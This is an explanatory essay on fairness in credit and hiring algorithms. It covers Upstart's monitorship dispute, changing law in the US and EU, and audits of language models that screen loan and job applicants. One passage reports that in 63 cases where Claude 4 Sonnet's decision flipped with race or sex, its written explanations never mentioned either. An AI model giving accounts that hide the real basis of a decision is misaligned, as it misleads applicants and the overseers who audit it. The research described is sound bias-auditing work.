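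The disagreement is about how to treat uncertainty. Upstart divides its past loans into five parts, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested the model on every part. The monitor used the variation in error across the parts to calculate that the model's average error was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. It proposed that Upstart accept any fairer model whose average error fell within that range, since Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty when it deployed its own model.

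An invented example shows why Upstart objected.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 100 | 120 | 90 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| Alternative's error | 105 | 125 | 95 | 115 | 135 | 115 |

By the monitor's method, the existing model's average is uncertain by about 7 points, so the alternative, which is 5 points worse, falls within that range. But the alternative is worse in all five parts, and all the variation in the table arises because some parts are hard to predict for both models. Upstart therefore compared the two models part by part, and found the alternative plainly less accurate.

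Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters to the business, which was the legal question. Regulation B's old commentary referred to whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means. Some lenders allow an alternative to lose up to 5 percent on their chosen measure of accuracy, because they wouldn't rebuild a model over a smaller decline. Upstart usually ignored improvements of less than 1 point when deciding whether an update was worthwhile. It replied that its position was different because its business depends on predicting as accurately as possible.

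The monitor knew of no court decision that settled the question, and accepted that a court might side with Upstart. But it warned that a rule against any loss of accuracy would turn the search into "window-dressing". Developers have already tuned the existing model to score as high as possible on accuracy, so almost any alternative will score a little worse. Upstart said its stricter approach could still narrow gaps substantially, a claim the monitor did not check.

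Upstart also developed its own search technique, in which a second model detects group differences in the first model's results and the first model is trained to reduce them. It planned to use this for approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.80, because of the cost. It separately proposed lower interest rates for applicants in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse the proposal. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the main disagreement unresolved.

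### Whether the gain is real

Results from old loans may not hold up on new ones. The monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse than the simplified model. On loans from the first three months of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better in two of the five parts of that data.

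This suggests that small differences in accuracy may not last once conditions change. But the monitor had used data up to early 2021 to decide which inputs to leave out of the alternative model, so information from the test had already influenced it. The data also covered only people Upstart had approved.

That test measured accuracy, but the narrower approval gap needs checking too. When a developer picks the fairest of many models, its gap is probably narrow partly by chance, because of which applicants were used for the comparison. The gap may be wider among new applicants, so the developer should measure it again on people whose data wasn't used to choose the model.

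A higher approval ratio can also hide a model's lower accuracy for the group it is meant to help. The 2025 audit of an automated lender found that its model underestimated Black borrowers' risk, and a search that considered only approvals could make such an error worse. The monitor's rules excluded alternatives that predicted risk much less accurately for a different protected group, but the monitor did not complete that check on Model 2 because Upstart had already moved on from that model.

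### Choosing a model by its effect on groups

The CFPB's complaint that the effects test encourages lenders to balance approvals by race could also apply to this kind of search. In the invented table, Alternative A approves 590 people from the first group, compared with 600 under the existing model. Some of the people who are no longer approved could say they would have received a loan if the lender had not been trying to help the other group.

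The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B) Proposed Rule* (2025) reply that the test never required lenders to disadvantage anyone because of a protected characteristic. A defender of the search could add that Alternative A does not use anyone's group as an input and gives the same result to any two people with the same file. The existing model is not inherently more neutral, since its developers chose it from many possible models without looking at its effects.

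I think this defence works best when the two models are about equally accurate, because then nobody has a strong claim to the results of one over the other. It gets weaker as the loss of accuracy grows. With Alternative B, the lender would accept many more defaults to change the balance between groups, and it would need a reason other than finding the best model. Asurity notes that techniques that use race in training raise a further legal problem, even if the finished model never uses it.

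### Who can still test a model

In 2023 the head of the CFPB's fair-lending office called rigorous searches for fairer models a critical part of a lender's compliance work. Now that the Bureau has dropped the effects test, for loans other than mortgages, lenders have little federal reason to search for fairer models.

Lenders can still test themselves for discrimination. Regulation B lets them ask applicants about race for this purpose if they explain that answering is voluntary. But Kumar and colleagues report that lenders very rarely do so, possibly because the results could help someone sue them. Upstart's monitor had to estimate applicants' race instead.

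States have more room to act. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* presents the Earnest settlement as an example of states stepping in as federal enforcement shrinks. Massachusetts alleged that the college default rate's unequal effects broke the federal credit law and therefore state law, and that using the rate was also unfair and discriminatory under the state's own consumer protection law. The new federal rule undercuts the first argument but not the second. In 2024 the attorney general had already advised companies that the state's existing laws apply to algorithms.

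New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that set out how disparate-impact claims work under its discrimination law, which covers lending. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI systems that make important decisions, including loan decisions, but legislators postponed its effective date.

The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Developers must examine their data for bias and document how the system works, and regulators can demand to see the records. The Act also lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias when other data isn't sufficient. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so lenders are likely to have more time. The Act sets no limit on the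 gap in approval rates between groups, so European regulators must decide how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model.

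## Language models as judges of people

Upstart's monitor could compare models because each one turned known inputs into the same kind of prediction. A large language model is harder to compare this way because it can read almost any document and answer almost any question about it, including whether someone deserves a loan or a job interview. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, then adjust it to give answers that people rate highly.

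Lenders don't normally let a language model decide on loans by itself, as Cook and Kazinnik (2025) acknowledge in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*. But recruitment platforms already use language models to screen CVs and interview candidates, according to Karvonen and Marks (2025) in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Much of the evidence on whether these models judge people impartially therefore comes from hiring.

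### The argument from auditability

The best argument for AI decision-makers is that bias is easier to trace in an algorithm than in a person, which can be true even if the algorithm is prejudiced. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, treats discrimination law as mainly a problem of identifying the cause of a decision. When a loan officer refuses someone, an investigator has to guess the cause, and the officer may not know it either. With an algorithm, the investigator can ask what the developers chose to predict, which inputs they allowed and whose records they used, and can test each choice separately.

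An examiner can rerun an application through a language model with one fact changed, just as with a points table. If the test finds a fault, one correction applies to every later applicant, whereas a bank with 1,000 loan officers would have to retrain all of them.

Kleinberg and colleagues thought it naive, even dangerous, to equate "algorithmic" with "objective", because people still make the choices behind an algorithm, and those choices strongly affect its results. They argue only that algorithms make bias easier to find and fix if someone looks for it. Credit scoring supports this fairly well. The Federal Reserve could refit a credit score to see how race affected its weights, but nobody could do the same with the judgment of the Boston loan officers.

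### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, put software called Diella in charge of public procurement, the contracts that the state awards to private firms, and presented it as a minister who would fight corruption. Nobody can bribe software, but people can still decide which bids it sees and what a winning bid must contain.

The news site 24 Orë, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported that the agency that built Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders (*Diella, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*). *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026), by the journalist Katerina Sula, called Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert funds. These are allegations, but they show why the builder of a supposedly incorruptible AI judge needs as much scrutiny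 as a human judge.

Diella seems to have decided very little. In October 2026, more than a year after Diella's appointment, the economy minister was still promising that public procurement would begin using AI that autumn (Abc News, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, 2026). When Rama presented a new central purchasing system, he said that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions (the government's Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*).

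Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the presidential decrees behind Diella's appointment. The court refused on 8 October 2026, mainly because it found that the decrees had no legal effect of their own that it could review and that the lawmakers had no standing. It also said that using AI cannot transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The full ruling, published a month later, described Diella as an AI platform and not an official (24 Orë's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026)). On that view, a person will have to answer for any rigged contract that Diella approves.

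### What made scorecards testable

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote mostly about algorithms that predict a recorded outcome from recorded inputs. A language model can lack three properties that make a scorecard easy to test.

| Property | Scorecard | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of inputs | The invented card asks three questions with two answers each, so an examiner can check all eight kinds of applicant | Anything in the text can affect the answer, including a name, a club or a turn of phrase |
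| The same answer to the same file | Always | Only while the model, its settings and every word of the instructions stay the same |
| A target checked against outcomes | Repayment, which the lender records | Plausible text that people rate highly, and often nobody records whether the judgment was right |

Part of the argument from auditability still applies to language models, because researchers can change one fact and compare the answers. They have done this on a scale that no study of loan officers could match.

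### What a model picks up from the text

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025) reports the first large test in lending, which is now mainly of historical interest. In April 2024, Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six copies of each, one for every combination of race (Black or white) and three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also recommended higher rates for Black applicants.

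Because no lender would write the borrower's race on the form, the researchers also tested applications that gave a name instead. Applicants with distinctively Black names were approved 1.3 percentage points less often and offered interest rates 0.10 percentage points higher. Naming the city in each state with the largest share of Black residents, instead of the one with the smallest, raised rates by 0.06 percentage points. These effects are much smaller than those of stating race, but a points table doesn't include names.

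Newer tests have found larger neighbourhood effects. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications from 2023, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They also gave the models a second version of each application that changed only the neighbourhood, to a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area with nearly the same relative income. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 percent of applicants from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0 percent of the same people with a white neighbourhood on the application. Two other models also refused applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often, while Mistral-7B showed almost no difference.

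The public records leave out credit scores, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood for lack of better information. The researchers also used a prompt format that the models had not been trained on. The result is best read as a warning about using inexpensive models on applications with little credit information, since large commercial models could behave differently.

Removing obvious clues to race, such as names, would help only partly. Karvonen and Marks took names off CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. Several models then favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Writing style can also affect a model's judgement, and an employer can't remove it from an application as easily as a name. In a 2024 experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita,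 Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), text in African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs.

These are proxies, like renting on the invented card, but nobody has listed them. The Federal Reserve could examine 312 characteristics one at a time, whereas an examiner working with free text has to think of a clue before testing for it.

### Instructions that work until the wording changes

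Bowen and colleagues also found that adding the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" eliminated the approval gap between Black and white applicants and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 points to 0.14. A reminder to obey fair-lending law removed only about 70 percent of the approval gap and 30 percent of the rate gap.

If adding one sentence to a prompt can remove a gap, another sentence can presumably bring it back, whereas a scorecard gives a renter the same 20 points however the bank words its request. Cook and Kazinnik suspected that such instructions hide a bias without removing it. They told open models that a Black or a white man with a given credit score had walked into a bank. Among men with poor scores, a Mistral model quoted Black men higher interest rates than white men but was more confident about approving Black men's loans. Testing only one of these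 answers would have given a misleading picture of the model.

Karvonen and Marks tested whether the reassuring result held in more realistic conditions. They first asked models to accept or reject CVs that were identical except for signs of race and sex. Four anti-bias instructions kept the gaps close to zero, as earlier research had found. Then they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt and the anti-bias instructions still in place, the gap for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from 2 points to 11. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was between 6 and 9. All the gaps favoured Black candidates.

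Asking the larger models to reason step by step before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back. An employer might reasonably make any of these changes in an afternoon without thinking the system needed a new audit.

The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when the candidate's race or sex changed. None of the model's written explanations mentioned race or sex. Loan officers' stated reasons could mislead in the same way, but anyone with access to the model can rerun a file with a different race or sex and see whether the decision changes.

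Agarwal and colleagues tested three anti-bias instructions and found that such instructions can increase bias. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap in refusals from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general reminder about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised the gap for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 4.1 points to 6.8.

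The wording of a job advertisement also matters. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in an advertisement led open models to favour non-white candidates, while coded language about cultural fit led them to favour white ones. A recruiter who rewrites an advertisement may therefore change which candidates are selected, even if the model stays the same.

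Editing a model's internal calculations may be a more reliable fix than giving it instructions. Karvonen and Marks compared these calculations for texts about Black and white people and found a direction that tracked race. If the signal along that direction averages 4 for one group and −2 for the other, the edit sets it to 1, the midpoint, for everyone. In the open models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, including the one with college clubs. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Cook and Kazinnik's related method was less effective, reducing gaps in loan terms by about a third on average and by 70 percent at best. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have.

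### Gaps that favour women and minorities

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied a well-known field experiment in which researchers sent fictitious applications to large American companies. They made 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They matched the pairs to about 6,000 real job advertisements and asked fourteen models whether to call each candidate.

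The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave different answers for the two names in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. The field experiment found a slightly smaller gap, 1.6 points, among human employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

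OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either test. This is the best evidence that a model can treat names equally, and the model did so because of its training, without a special instruction. The researchers suspect that developers first overcorrected and then improved their methods. But the researchers tested every model with one fixed prompt and a one-word answer. Karvonen and Marks's models had also looked fair in a similarly simple setting, until company details were added.

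Other tests still find an advantage for men. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) ran several medium-sized open models on 332,044 real job advertisements and found that most recommended men more often, especially for better-paid jobs. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs by adding different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions to the same work history, education and skills. They asked five models to estimate a salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1 to 2.8 percent higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role.

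Part of that gap comes from the descriptions, since the researchers described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". When they used the same descriptions for both, the male name and pronouns still raised the estimate for three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but for only one of four acting as a senior expert.

So a model may invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less. The contrast is even sharper for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest preference for Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test and the largest penalty for minority neighbourhoods in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage test. Whether this model is biased for or against minorities depends on the task and the clue to race.

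A gap in favour of a disadvantaged group is still unequal treatment of people with the same file, even if it looks like a welcome correction. Nobody at the company chose it or could say how large it should be. American law forbids lenders to treat similar applicants differently by race in either direction. An employer that wanted to help a particular group would be unwise to rely on a preference that disappears with the next version of the software.

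### Judgments that nobody checks

Lenders eventually find out when a credit score was wrong, at least for the people they approve. When a language model rates a CV or suggests a salary, there may never be an outcome to compare its output with. Gao and colleagues can show that a model treats two names differently, but not which of two real candidates would have done the job better, because their profiles are invented.

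Bowen and colleagues came closest to an outcome test. They matched 1,000 approved loans from 2022 to later payment records and asked GPT-4 Turbo to suggest an interest rate for each loan without telling it the borrower's race. The suggested rates were strongly correlated with the lenders' rates, and predicted which borrowers would fall behind even after accounting for the lenders' rates. Once the researchers controlled for credit risk, the model suggested similar rates for Black and white borrowers. When the prompt included race, it suggested substantially higher rates for Black borrowers, although they fell behind no more often than white borrowers.

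This is a point in the technology's favour, because a general-purpose model with no special training had learned something real about credit risk. It also shows the effect of not fitting a model to repayment. Repayment data would have given no reason to add that penalty, because race did not predict late payment among these borrowers. The language model had learned it from somewhere in its training text.

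In Agarwal and colleagues' study, real lenders had refused every applicant and recorded why, but the models' reasons matched those records poorly. On average, only 21 to 40 percent of the reasons given by either the model or the lender were given by both. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often for applicants from minority neighbourhoods, although the file contained no credit history. Mistral-7B refused the two versions of each application at almost the same rate, but it gave the reason "other" for 51.3 percent of refusals in New York's Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7 percent for the same people in white ones. An applicant can't act on a refusal notice that lists "other", and an examiner who compared only refusal rates would have missed this difference.

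Average results can also hide gaps between smaller groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of a partly automated public employment service, covering about 497,000 candidate and vacancy records from 2017 to 2022. The overall figures looked equal, but there were disparities by salary and age, and among people who belonged to more than one group.

American courts may soon have to decide who is legally responsible for such systems. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software, which many large companies use, discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

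### An experiment with real interviews

The most favourable evidence comes from a system that interviewed applicants but left the hiring decision to people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The study covered about 70,000 applications and randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, a voice system built on a language model, or a choice between the two. The system followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and disclosed at the start that it was an AI. A human recruiter then reviewed every interview, along with the applicant's test results, and decided whether to make an offer.

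Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73 percent got an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of the others. They were also 17 percent more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later. The company's recruiters had predicted the opposite. When applicants could choose, 78 percent picked the AI. Of those assigned to it, however, 5 percent ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and 7 percent had technical problems.

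In a survey, 3.30 percent of the applicants interviewed by the AI reported discrimination because of their sex, compared with 5.98 percent of those interviewed by people. These figures reflect what applicants felt, and don't establish that equally good men and women got equal offers. But nearly halving the share of applicants who felt discriminated against is a gain in itself.

The better results probably come from consistency. The AI covered more of the required topics on average, and the 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's study describes the AI's interviews as more uniform from one applicant to the next, while still adapting to what people said. In that study, the people hired were also no less productive. Similarly, a language model that reads 10,000 CVs under one fixed instruction may vary less than 100 recruiters would, but a small change to the instruction could shift all 10,000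 answers at once.

Recruiters judged the human interviews they had conducted themselves, but they had not conducted the AI interviews they judged. Some of the benefit may have come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a company could do by having one person interview and another judge. The study also covers one company and one kind of job, and Jabarian later took an unpaid advisory post at that company.

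Even so, the company could check this system in a way most users of language models can't, because it recorded who started work and who stayed. But like a lender, it learned nothing about the people it turned away.
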